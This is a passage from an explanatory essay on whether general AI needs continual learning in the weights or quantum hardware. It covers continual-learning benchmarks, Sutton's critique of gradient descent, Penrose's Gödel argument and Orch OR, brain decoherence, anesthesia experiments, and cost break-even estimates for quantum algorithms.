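In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel replied that models already do something like human continual learning within their input. Since this ability emerged from training on long texts, he thought similar training might extend it over longer periods. He also suggested letting a model trigger its own fine-tuning at any time, and using reinforcement learning to reward it for doing so effectively. He took no position on whether this would work, and researchers had told him that the simplest version, fine-tuning on everything the model observes, works badly.

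Javed accepts that some knowledge can stay in the input but insists that the weights must also be able to change. He points to people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. Written notes would hardly be enough for that. Some intellectual skills, such as judging which research idea is promising, are also hard to write down.

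### How well deployed systems learn on the job

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests how much models benefit from experience in six kinds of work. In one, the model answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure labels, and scored higher if it used fewer queries. Halfway through, the names of the tables changed. Each system did the work once with access to its past experience and once without. The gain from experience is the improvement as a share of the largest possible improvement. If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, the gain is 15/60, or 25%.

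Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with its whole history in the input. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the plain history and 8.6% with a more elaborate system that maintained a "playbook" of lessons and cost more than three times as much. The systems often stuck to early mistakes despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October, is closer to an ordinary job. It has 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in one professional role, and later assignments depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent lists the bug fixes that a chip design needs, then uses that list to test and repair the design. The best system, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Giving agents feedback and a second attempt added a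 median of 5.3 percentage points. These scores reflect skill at the work as well as learning. The scoring is also strict, because one unmet requirement fails an assignment and a final failure rules out all the later ones.

Sutton is therefore right that current models learn poorly from experience. But both tests kept the weights fixed, so they can't show that changing the weights would work better. Better ways of storing experience may also help a lot, as they seem to have for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

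METR's time horizons don't settle the question either, because METR compares models with people who are new to a project. An employee with a year's experience on it would be much harder to match.

Developers can also put new knowledge into the weights by retraining. Dohare and colleagues note that developers usually add a lot of new data by training a new network from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a language model. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, has a cheaper method. According to Javed, it collects data from many users of its autocomplete model, Tab, and updates the model in large batches. He counts this as continual learning, and it means that the weights of some deployed models do change. He complains that one user can't teach a personal copy something specific, and that most agents have only a single stream of experience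 to learn from.

Whether regular retraining is enough for general AI depends on how much of a job a person learns within days, and how much of that can't be put in the model's input and notes because it is too extensive or too hard to describe. An employer could still use gradient descent to update a model every night on the company's records, mixing in older examples to limit forgetting.

### Is gradient descent to blame?

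Sutton's most direct criticism of gradient descent is about generalization, which he defines as the effect that training on one thing has on others. "Gradient descent will not make you generalize well," he told Patel. It finds a solution to the problems in its training, and if several solutions exist, "there's nothing in the algorithms that will cause them to generalize well". He believes that networks that do generalize well do so because researchers kept adjusting them until they did. He regards catastrophic forgetting as a case of bad generalization.

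The lunch example fits this description. Prices of $3 and $3 explained the first receipts as well as $1 and $5 did, and gradient descent settled on $3 and $3, which later caused trouble. But no learning method could have found the true prices from those receipts alone. The choice also wasn't arbitrary, because gradient descent starting from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Dohare and colleagues cite evidence that it also tends to favor relatively simple solutions in deep networks. These preferences don't guarantee good generalization, but they make "nothing in the algorithms" too strong a claim.

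Patel offered the models' success in mathematics and programming as evidence of generalization. Sutton replied that nobody knows exactly what the models had seen in training, and that finding the solution to a problem that has only one doesn't count as generalization. Training data is harder to use as an explanation for Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis, since nobody had proved it before November 2026. Sutton could still call mathematics a special case. He compares it to planning with known rules, whereas an agent in the physical world has to learn the consequences of its actions.

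Sutton's complaints about goals and imitation don't concern gradient descent. Reinforcement learning gives a model a goal, and it usually works by following gradients. Sutton invented some of the main techniques for doing this. On imitation, Patel replies that human text provides a starting point. A model with random weights would almost never solve an olympiad problem, so it would get almost no rewards to learn from. He compares this with two Go programs, AlphaGo, which began with human games, and AlphaZero, which did not. AlphaZero was better, but both were superhuman.

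Patel concedes that language models' lack of continual learning is a real gap, and so is their inefficient use of data, which Chollet also criticizes. He expects that if language models reach general AI first, the systems they build will follow Sutton's vision. Sutton would then be right about the best design, but the first general AI would not have needed it.

Loss of plasticity is the part of Sutton's objection most relevant to gradient descent, and even there he wants to add to the method rather than abandon it. He says that new units should appear "without following gradients", because gradients find new ideas too slowly, and that backpropagation then tests which of those units are worth keeping.

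## Penrose's argument and the idea of a quantum brain

Chollet and Sutton want machines to learn differently. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose makes a more radical claim, that no computer program could understand mathematics as people do. His name often comes up in discussions of quantum AI because he also thinks the brain relies on quantum physics, but his argument, if it works, applies to quantum computers too.

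### From Gödel's theorem to the mind

Penrose's argument starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem about formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof precise enough for a computer to check every step. Any program that produces mathematical truths corresponds to some formal system.

Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics of his book *Shadows of the Mind*, restricts the argument to statements of the form "this program never stops." For example, a program that looks for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will run forever, and anyone who knows some arithmetic can see why. Another program might list everything a formal system F can prove and stop if it finds a contradiction. G(F), the statement that this program never stops, amounts to the claim that F is consistent. Gödel proved that if F is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, F can't prove G(F).

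The simple version of the argument has four steps:

1. Suppose a program captures every method by which mathematicians can establish that something is true. Those methods then form a formal system, F.
2. Mathematicians trust their methods, so they can see that F never leads to a contradiction and that G(F) is true.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F can't prove G(F).
4. Mathematicians can therefore establish something that F can't, so F did not capture all their methods.

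Adding G(F) to F as a new axiom doesn't help, because the larger system has an unprovable statement of its own.

The second step is the weak one. A computer can follow Gödel's reasoning as well as a person can. It can't prove that its own rules are consistent, but it isn't obvious that people can prove this about theirs. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) points out that a program equivalent to a mathematician might be as complicated as a brain and look nothing like a tidy list of axioms. Nobody could inspect such a program and certify it free of contradictions. A program is sound if it proves only truths. Chalmers accepts that people don't reason with a program they can know to be sound, but he sees no threat to AI in this, because people could be running a sound program without being able to tell that it is.

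Penrose finds this far-fetched because the program would have to handle mathematics beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and such mathematics did nothing to help our ancestors survive. He thinks natural selection favored a general ability to understand, and that this ability isn't a computation. If developers built a robot mathematician instead, they would know the procedures they used, and Penrose argues that they could work out the robot's formal system from those procedures.

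Neither point is convincing. Natural selection could just as well have favored a general learning ability that is computational. And knowing how a system was built is not enough to certify it. Developers know exactly how gradient descent adjusts a language model's weights, but they can't prove from this that every statement it outputs will be true.

### Can people know that they are consistent?

Penrose has a second argument, which doesn't require anyone to inspect F. A mathematician who is shown F could reason as follows:

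1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F contains all the methods of proof open to me. My methods are sound, so F is sound.
2. Add the statement "I am F" to F, and call the result F′. On this assumption the added statement is true, so F′ is sound as well, and G(F′) is true.
3. F′ can't prove G(F′). But I have just established it using only my own methods and the assumption that I am F, which is all that F′ contains.
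4. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers thinks this argument is much better than the first, but that Penrose blames the wrong assumption. He adapts a result suggested to him by Daryl McCullough, another of the nine critics, to show that people who are certain of their own consistency run into a contradiction even without the assumption that they are computers. A standard construction produces a sentence S that is equivalent to "I do not believe S". Someone who believed S would also believe that they didn't believe it. On reflection, they would notice that they did, so their beliefs would be inconsistent. A person who is certain of being consistent can therefore conclude "I do not believe S". But that is equivalent to S, so the person now believes S, which contradicts the conclusion.

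Penrose replies that this happens only if the reasoner may make any kind of assertion. He imagines a reasoner that asserts only statements of the form "this program never stops", and asserts all the true ones and no false ones. No computer could do this, but the reasoner can trust itself without contradiction, because "I do not believe S" cannot be put in that form. If the reasoner were a computer, a program could list its beliefs and stop on reaching S, so "I do not believe S" would mean that this program never stops.

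This is a good answer to the objection that certainty about one's own consistency is always contradictory. However, it shows only that a reasoner who isn't a computer could have such certainty, and the argument works only if people have it. Mathematicians trust their methods, but they have sometimes been wrong to do so. For example, Gottlob Frege tried to formalize set theory, and his system turned out to be inconsistent.

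Penrose answers that mistakes can be corrected and that his argument is about what people could perceive in principle. He concedes that real mathematicians may fall well short of this ideal, and that it may not seem unreasonable to think they are computers even if the ideal is beyond computation. He then asks how mere computers could recognize the ideal well enough to aim for it. The question is interesting, but the case for general AI needs only his concession, because general AI has to match real people, not an ideal mathematician.

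Penrose also predicted that sensitive questioning would expose a computer that lacked genuine understanding. His book includes an imaginary conversation with a robot mathematician, but he wrote in 1996 that he certainly did not believe a computer-controlled robot could talk in such an "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding" way. Language models now talk this way every day, and in November 2026 one of them, Claude, did much of the work of proving the Riemann hypothesis. These successes don't refute the argument from Gödel's theorem, since a proof checked in Lean stays inside one formal system. But they show that computation can produce much more of what looks like understanding than Penrose expected.

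### Why the argument excludes quantum computers

An ordinary computer can run any quantum computation, however slowly. It could therefore eventually prove any statement that a quantum computer could, and Gödel's theorem applies to both. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, blame some of the excitement about quantum AI on the misconception that quantum computers can solve problems that no ordinary computer could solve even with unlimited time.

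Penrose's argument therefore requires physics that no computer can simulate. He expects it to come from a future theory uniting quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity, and acknowledges that "this theory has yet to be discovered".

His argument requires more than that. An oracle is a hypothetical device that always correctly determines whether an ordinary program will stop. A computer with an oracle could do things that no ordinary computer can, but a version of Gödel's reasoning applies to it as well, and to machines with more powerful oracles. Penrose accepts that the missing theory must go beyond a hierarchy of such machines, and that this leads into "very nebulous areas of mathematical logic".

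This makes it more likely that the difficulty comes from reasoning about oneself and has little to do with computers. McCullough reached that conclusion in a passage Sarma (2006) quotes in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*. He agreed that people can't formalize their own reasoning and be absolutely certain the result is consistent, but saw this as a limit on how anyone can reason about their own reasoning, which gives people no advantage over machines.

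If Penrose is right, the quantum computers that Google and IonQ are building would be no more capable of human understanding than a laptop, and general AI would need a machine based on physics that nobody has discovered.

### Microtubules and gravity

Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, an anesthesiologist, have proposed that the new physics could act in the brain's microtubules. These are hollow tubes, about 25 nanometers wide, that form part of the internal scaffolding of cells. Their walls consist of a protein called tubulin, which can switch between slightly different shapes. In the theory, many tubulins enter a superposition of two shapes.

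In standard quantum mechanics, a superposition can last indefinitely if nothing disturbs it. Penrose thinks that gravity makes it unstable. Matter curves space and time, so a superposition of two arrangements of matter is also a superposition of two curvatures, and nature soon has to choose between them. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, give the time this takes as

t = ħ/E

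where ħ is a constant of quantum mechanics and E is the gravitational energy associated with separating the two arrangements. A larger superposition has a larger E and collapses sooner. The original theory set t at 25 milliseconds, to match brain waves that repeat 40 times a second. This requires a superposition of about 20 billion tubulins. The name of the theory, orchestrated objective reduction or Orch OR, refers to this kind of collapse ("reduction"), which the microtubules supposedly organize.

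Each collapse would produce a moment of consciousness, and the resulting shapes could change the strength of connections between neurons. In ordinary quantum mechanics, the outcome is random. Penrose suggests that it follows a rule that no computer could carry out. But it is random in the most similar physical theories he discusses, and he calls his reasons for expecting otherwise "far from conclusive".

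Penrose's argument implies that quantum computation in microtubules could not provide understanding, although supporters often describe microtubules as quantum computers. Only the collapse of the quantum state could provide it, and only if the collapse follows a non-computable rule.

### How long quantum states last in the brain

A superposition is useful only while it stays isolated. If its two parts affect a passing molecule differently, the molecule carries away information about them, and the parts can no longer interfere with each other. This process, called decoherence, is why many quantum computers need extreme cold, whereas the brain is warm, wet and full of moving ions.

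In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, the physicist Max Tegmark (1999) estimated how fast decoherence happens in a neuron. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would therefore have about a million ions on both sides of the membrane at once, and a single collision with any of them would reveal its position and end the superposition. With only one ion, the superposition would last about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. With a million, such a collision would happen a million times sooner, after about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

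Tegmark considered an electrical disturbance in two places along a microtubule at once. The nearest ion outside the tube would destroy this superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Thought and speech take from a hundredth of a second to a second, at least 100 billion times longer.

In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied that Tegmark had analyzed the wrong theory. In Orch OR, the atomic nuclei in a tubulin move only about the width of a nucleus, roughly ten million times less than the distance Tegmark assumed. Such a small shift is much harder for the surroundings to detect. With this and other corrections, they calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They also suggested that a gel might form around bundles of microtubules and keep ions away, which would lengthen that time about a thousandfold.

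| Source | What is in superposition | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | a firing neuron | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ seconds |
| Tegmark | an electrical disturbance in a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ seconds |
| Hagan and colleagues | tubulin shapes | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds |
| Hagan and colleagues | tubulin shapes, shielded by gel | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds |

The objection about distance is reasonable, so Tegmark's figure for microtubules shouldn't count as a refutation of Orch OR. But even the corrected time is at least 250 times shorter than the 25 milliseconds in the original theory. Only the gel's shielding would make the time long enough, and that effect is assumed rather than measured. Hagan and colleagues also object that under Tegmark's formula superpositions decay faster in the cold, when in practice cold preserves them. Their own formula has the same defect, which casts doubt on both sets of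 estimates.

Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, disagreed with parts of both papers, concluding that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence but that Tegmark had not ruled out every kind of quantum brain. Penrose himself called it a fundamental problem to explain how a quantum state could survive in microtubules and, harder still, spread between neurons.

A 2014 version of Orch OR requires superpositions to last only 10⁻⁷ seconds. Because a faster collapse requires more mass, about 10¹⁵ tubulins must take part, some 50,000 times as many as before. The collapses would occur ten million times a second, much faster than thoughts do. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that vibrations with slightly different frequencies combine to give slower rhythms, as two nearly identical musical notes produce a slow beat.

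The neuroscientist Christof Koch and the physicist Klaus Hepp made a more general criticism in *Quantum mechanics in the brain* (2006). Neurons communicate through electrical spikes and chemical signals. These involve thousands of ions and molecules and destroy any superposition, so a neuron either spikes or doesn't, and it can send and receive only classical information. Hagan and colleagues agree that superpositions of firing neurons are unlikely, and Orch OR doesn't use them. A neuron could still do a quantum computation internally and pass on a classical result, as a quantum computer does. But Orch OR requires a single quantum computation spread over many neurons, which would need some connection between them other than spikes and chemical signals.

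### What the anesthesia experiments measured

If consciousness depends on quantum states in microtubules, anesthetics might work by disrupting those states, and a drug that stabilizes microtubules might delay the effect. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the second prediction in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They repeatedly exposed eight rats to the anesthetic isoflurane, before and after giving them a drug of this type, and timed how long each rat took to lose the reflex of turning over when placed on its back. Seven of the eight took longer after receiving the drug, and the average increase across all eight was 69 seconds. The people doing the timing didn't know when a rat had received the drug.

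The sessions with the drug all came after the sessions without it, so the rats may have become used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that this could explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. But when they left out eight outlying measurements, the 95% confidence interval for the increase was only 13 to 43 seconds. Four other rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds, over a longer series of sessions. The effect may be real, but this experiment is too small and too poorly controlled to establish it.

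*Conscious active inference II*, from the same laboratory, reports that a later study in mice "dramatically confirmed" that drugs acting on microtubules interact with isoflurane. It also mentions a study of surgery patients in which those who had received microtubule-stabilizing chemotherapy were slightly resistant to anesthesia. Such chemotherapy generally enters the brain poorly, so this finding only weakly supports an effect on neurons. Ma and Wang think the animal results strengthen the case that anesthetics target microtubules, but they want larger studies by independent laboratories.

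None of these experiments measured a quantum property. Microtubules also transport material inside neurons, so a drug that stabilizes them could change the response to an anesthetic through ordinary chemistry. According to *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia (DoA) evaluation methods in laboratory animals*, isoflurane works mainly by strengthening signals that inhibit neurons. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* reports that defects in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, also alter sensitivity to anesthetics.

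Other researchers have looked for quantum effects more directly, in microtubules outside the body. In one experiment, energy from absorbed light traveled about 6.6 nanometers through a microtubule. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that isoflurane cut this distance to 5.8 nanometers and another anesthetic cut it to 5.6. Ma and Wang think quantum effects probably help the energy travel. But 6.6 nanometers is less than the length of one tubulin unit, and Orch OR requires a superposition of billions of these units.

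Experiments with isotopes, which are versions of an element with different nuclei, have given mixed results. Ma and Wang cite evidence that xenon isotopes with different nuclear spins, a quantum property, differ in strength as anesthetics. In mice, however, two calcium isotopes that also differ in spin had the same effect on anesthesia. Even if the xenon result holds up, spin might only change the speed of a chemical reaction, which would be a quantum effect but not a quantum computation.

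### The brain as an existence proof

People are generally intelligent, so the physical processes in their brains must be sufficient for general intelligence. If those processes are effectively classical, meaning that the brain doesn't compute with superpositions, then general intelligence doesn't require quantum hardware. The brain could be classical in this sense even though all chemistry depends on quantum mechanics, as do the transistors in an ordinary chip.

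The evidence suggests that the brain is not a quantum computer. *Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?* (Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues, 2006) adds to the physical arguments by pointing out that no psychological evidence shows that mathematical thinking or consciousness needs a quantum explanation. If brains were quantum computers, we might also expect people to be good at problems on which quantum computers have a large advantage, such as factoring large numbers, but people are very bad at this.

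If the brain works classically, it gives us no reason to think that general AI needs quantum hardware. Today's chips might still be too slow for general AI, and gradient descent might still fail to find the right weights.

Evidence of quantum computation in the brain would not show that general AI needs quantum hardware. Simulating such a brain exactly might be impractical on ordinary chips, but an AI doesn't have to copy a brain. Similarly, birds may sense the Earth's magnetic field through a quantum effect involving electron spins, but a compass can find north without copying that mechanism.

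### Consciousness and capability

Spiropulu and Neven describe a proposal, co-written by one of them, that a moment of consciousness occurs whenever a quantum state enters a superposition, rather than when the superposition collapses, as Penrose proposes in Orch OR. They also argue that a machine governed by deterministic laws can't have free will, that adding random numbers wouldn't give it any, and that a superposition's formation is when a real choice can occur.

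They propose to test this by linking a person's brain to a quantum computer, without destroying the quantum states of either, and checking whether the person's experience expands in a controlled way. As a first step, they suggest testing xenon isotopes on fruit flies and on small pieces of lab-grown brain tissue. They report early, unpublished data in which the isotopes differ in anesthetic strength.

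Taken literally, the proposal applies to far more than brains and quantum computers, because particles in ordinary chips constantly enter superpositions. It therefore needs a further condition to explain why a person is conscious and a laptop is not. Chalmers raised a related objection to Penrose, that it is no clearer how a quantum process in a microtubule could produce experience than how a computation could.

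Chalmers also distinguishes reproducing a person's behavior from producing consciousness. General AI is defined by the work it can do, so it requires only the first. A machine on ordinary chips might write software, run a company or prove theorems without having any experiences. Consciousness would matter for capability if it enabled people to do some intellectual task that an unconscious machine could not. Penrose argues from Gödel's theorem that mathematical understanding is such a task. Spiropulu and Neven don't identify any such task. If their experiment worked, it would be a discovery about experience, but it wouldn't show that an AI needs quantum hardware to do what people can do.

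## Using quantum computers to speed up neural networks

Even if the brain isn't a quantum computer, general AI might need more computing than ordinary chips can supply. IonQ's Peter Chapman made this case in 2020, in remarks that The Quantum Insider collected. He said the brain runs on chemistry as well as electricity, and that ordinary computers won't be able to simulate the chemistry inside a neuron "even after a million years". He also thought artificial neural networks had achieved very limited success.

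IonQ sells quantum computers, so Chapman had a commercial interest in this view. The view looks much less plausible now that neural networks do a great deal of intellectual work without simulating any chemistry. But Chapman also suggested that quantum computers could train models much faster, a claim that doesn't depend on how the brain works.

In *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025) surveyed quantum algorithms that might help build or run neural networks. They concluded that without a major breakthrough, quantum computers won't have a meaningful effect on deep learning in the next decade or two.

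### The price of a quantum operation

A quantum algorithm can take far fewer steps than an ordinary one and still lose, because each step costs more. For the same time and money, Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a graphics chip does about 10¹³ times as many operations as a quantum computer made of superconducting circuits. They multiply three factors:

- **Speed (10³):** a quantum operation takes about a thousand times as long as an arithmetic operation on a chip.
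- **Error correction (10²):** quantum operations currently fail about once in every 100 to 1,000 attempts, and the constant checking slows the machine about a hundredfold.
- **Parallelism (10⁸):** each dollar buys about a hundred million times as many simultaneous operations on a graphics chip.

Rental prices give the same total, a gap of about 10¹³ in operations per dollar. A small IBM quantum processor cost $1.60 per second. At two million steps per second and a hundredfold slowdown for error correction, a dollar would buy roughly 10⁴ corrected steps, or 10⁵ operations if several qubits work at once. An Nvidia H100 costs $2 to $4 per hour and performs up to 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a dollar buys about 10¹⁸.

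Graphics chips have their largest lead over quantum computers in parallel processing. Chapman had instead expected quantum computers to train models faster because they work in parallel while ordinary computers work serially.

The estimate is rough. The prices are for prototypes, and mass production could make quantum computers much cheaper. On the other hand, the comparison counts one quantum gate as one arithmetic operation, but multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes hundreds of gates, some of which run 10 to 100 times slower than basic gates.

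### The break-even point for Grover search

Grover's search for one item among many is easiest to follow with four items. The computer starts with an amplitude of ½ for each, and one round has two moves:

1. Flip the sign of the right item's amplitude, which gives ½, ½, ½ and −½. This only requires a test that recognizes the right item.
2. Reflect every amplitude about the average, which is now ¼. Each ½ becomes 0, and the −½ becomes 1.

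A measurement then gives the right item with certainty. With N items, the right one starts with an amplitude of 1/√N and gains about 2/√N per round at first, so the search takes roughly √N rounds.

An ordinary search takes about N steps. If each quantum step costs 10¹³ times as much, the two methods break even when

10¹³ × √N = N

which gives √N = 10¹³ and N = 10²⁶. At 20,000 corrected steps per second, the quantum search would take about 16 years. Extra machines help less than one might expect. If a hundred quantum computers each search a hundredth of the items, they finish in a tenth of the time, while a hundred ordinary chips finish in a hundredth.

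One possible use of Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, is choosing training settings, such as the step size. The largest search of this type that Gundlach and colleagues know of tried several hundred combinations. Their fuller model, which includes trends in hardware, puts the break-even point between quantum and classical search at 10²⁴ combinations. Grover's algorithm also fails easily if testing the same combination gives inconsistent results, and the loss after a training run usually depends partly on chance.

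### The break-even point for matrix multiplication

Neural networks spend most of their computing on matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers into a third. For tables with N rows and N columns, the ordinary method takes about N³ steps, because each of the N² entries in the result needs N multiplications. A quantum method takes about N² steps, ignoring a further factor that grows with the precision required. So the break-even point is

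10¹³ × N² = N³

or N = 10¹³. In Llama 3 405B, a large open model from Meta, the tables are about 16,000 wide. At that width, the quantum method takes a sixteen-thousandth of the steps but pays 10¹³ times as much for each, so it costs about 600 million times as much overall.

Ordinary methods have also improved in theory. The best one known to Gundlach and colleagues took about N^2.37 steps. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI lowered the exponent to 2.25 in October 2026 and then proved that no method using only the four arithmetic operations can do better. Against OpenAI's method, the quantum one would break even only at N = 10⁵². But ordinary methods of this kind are also too slow at practical sizes, so N³ is the fairer comparison.

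The same calculation works for other tasks, such as attention, the part of a transformer that compares each token with the others. Attention takes about N² steps for N tokens, and a quantum version could take about N^1.5 if most comparisons don't matter.

| Task | Ordinary steps | Quantum steps | Break-even size | Size in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing training settings | N | √N | 10²⁶ combinations | several hundred |
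| Matrix multiplication | N³ | N² | 10¹³ rows | about 16,000 |
| Attention | N² | N^1.5 | 10²⁶ tokens | far below 10¹³ |
| Analyzing a data set with an exponential speed-up | N | log N | 5 × 10¹⁴ items | about 10¹³ tokens |

Only the exponential speed-up has a break-even point anywhere near a practical size. If text collections doubled in size every year, they would reach it in about six years.

### HHL: an exponential speed-up with conditions

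Neural networks and quantum mechanics both rely heavily on linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Orzel says this is a reason people think the two might fit together, but that it isn't clear AI involves the right kind of linear algebra. The most important quantum algorithm in this area is HHL, which Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009. It solves systems of linear equations, Ax = b, where A is a table of known numbers, b is a list of known numbers and x is the list of unknowns.

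For example, the table of coefficients for the equations 2x₁ + x₂ = 3 and x₁ + 2x₂ = 0 stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 3 and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. The right-hand side, (3, 0), is 1.5 × (1, 1) plus 1.5 × (1, −1). Dividing the first part by 3 and the second by 1 undoes the stretching and gives 0.5 × (1, 1) plus 1.5 × (1, −1), which is the solution, (2, −1).

HHL does the same thing with amplitudes. It starts with a quantum state whose amplitudes are proportional to b, separates the state into such directions, and rescales each one. Twenty qubits have about a million amplitudes, so they can hold about a million unknowns. The running time grows with the logarithm of n, the number of unknowns, while a comparable ordinary method takes time proportional to n.

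But the answer is also a quantum state. In the example, its amplitudes are in the ratio 2 to −1, so a measurement gives "first unknown" 80% of the time and "second unknown" 20% of the time, and doesn't reveal the minus sign. Reading out the whole list takes about n repetitions or more, which cancels the exponential saving. Gundlach and colleagues list several conditions for keeping it, mostly from a 2015 article by Aaronson:

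- The computer can prepare the state for b quickly.
- Nearly all the entries in each row of A are 0.
- The largest and smallest stretching factors aren't too far apart. Their ratio is 3 in the example, and the running time grows in proportion to it.
- A isn't a mixture of a few simple patterns, because ordinary algorithms can also solve that case quickly.
- The user needs only a few facts about x, such as an average.

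Ordinary network training breaks several of these conditions because the tables of weights contain few zeros and the developer wants every weight at the end. A 2021 proposal that Neven co-wrote avoids part of the problem by using an extremely wide network, where training is close to solving linear equations that involve every pair of training examples. The conditions held for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but Gundlach and colleagues are unsure about other data. The method produces the trained network's answers but not its weights.

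Another idea is to use HHL for Newton's method, which is impractical for large networks on ordinary computers because it needs the full table of second derivatives. But moving data in and out of the quantum computer still takes at least about n steps for each update to n weights, and nobody has shown that this approach would beat gradient descent.

### Loading the data

HHL usually gets its input from QRAM, a proposed memory that can look up many addresses in superposition. In symbols, it performs

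Σ αⱼ|j⟩|0⟩ → Σ αⱼ|j⟩|mⱼ⟩

where j is an address, αⱼ is its amplitude and mⱼ is the number stored there. The quantum methods for matrix multiplication need QRAM too if their numbers come from ordinary storage.

The leading design arranges switches in a branching tree. For a million items, the tree has 20 levels and about a million switches, but each path to an item passes through only 20 of them, so errors build up slowly. However, error correction would have to cover every switch, and that work would cancel the speed advantage.

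Without error correction, the switches themselves have to be reliable enough. Gundlach and colleagues think this is feasible for algorithms like HHL, which need few lookups. A Grover search makes about √N lookups, so at its break-even size of 10²⁶ items, each switch would have to fail less than once in 10¹³ uses.

These problems might limit some algorithms to about 2⁴⁰ items, or a trillion. That is below the break-even size of 5 × 10¹⁴ for an exponential speed-up. If the cost gap narrowed a thousandfold, the break-even size would fall to about 4 × 10¹¹, and QRAM could be useful within its limits. (Some newer quantum methods do without QRAM.)

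### Dequantization

One of the best-known exponential speed-ups in quantum machine learning came from an algorithm that recommends products to customers. Its running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the numbers of products and customers. In 2018 Ewin Tang found an algorithm for ordinary computers whose running time also grows this way, which removed the exponential speed-up. Finding an ordinary algorithm that removes most of a quantum speed-up is now called dequantization.

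The quantum algorithm assumed that the data was already in a structure that made it easy to load. Tang gave the ordinary algorithm a similar advantage by letting it pick entries at random with probabilities proportional to their squares. From the list (3, 4), it picks the second entry with probability 16/25. Measuring a quantum state with amplitudes in the ratio 3 to 4 gives the same odds. If customers' tastes follow a few common patterns, a small sample of entries is enough for good recommendations.

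Tang and others then extended the approach to a broad class of problems in linear algebra. Kerenidis (2026), in *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning*, points out that some of the remaining quantum speed-ups are large, and that the new ordinary algorithms seem slower in practice than existing methods that work on the data directly. Kerenidis co-wrote the quantum recommendation algorithm and is affiliated with a quantum company, but the point is fair. Dequantization reduces many of the exponential speed-ups to smaller ones, which are much less likely to make up for a factor of 10¹³, but it doesn't prove that quantum computers are useless for these problems.

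### Hard search problems

Some intellectual work looks like a search through an enormous number of possibilities, and quantum computers might seem necessary for the hardest cases. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a formula. Each condition has three parts, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". With n variables, there are 2ⁿ choices. Problems in scheduling, design and proof can be translated into 3-SAT.

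A Grover search over all the choices takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or 1.414ⁿ. The best ordinary methods already took fewer, about 1.307ⁿ. For 100 variables, Grover search needs about 10¹⁵ steps and the ordinary methods need 4 × 10¹¹. Applying Grover's idea to the ordinary method's random guesses reduces the number of quantum steps to about 1.143ⁿ. With ordinary hardware doing 10¹³ steps for each quantum step, this version breaks even at about 224 variables, where it needs about 10¹³ steps and again takes about 16 years.

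In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic changed the theory. Since 1999, much of computer science had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least cⁿ steps, for some fixed c above 1. Both companies' models refuted it, with proofs that a computer has checked. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude model found the core of its algorithm without human input. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives OpenAI's running time, which is roughly

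2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. This exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n. For large enough n, an ordinary computer therefore needs fewer steps than a Grover search over all the choices, and fewer than the improved quantum version too.

These algorithms would be faster only on formulas far larger than any practical one. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's main algorithm tries every choice unless the formula has at least 2^(10¹⁰) variables. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's version and estimated that it would start to beat the best earlier methods at about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm with the same general plan can beat those methods below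 about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so better tuning won't make this approach useful.

In practice, people solve such problems with programs that learn from dead ends, and these programs can handle many large formulas that have a helpful structure. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the new approach will never beat these programs.

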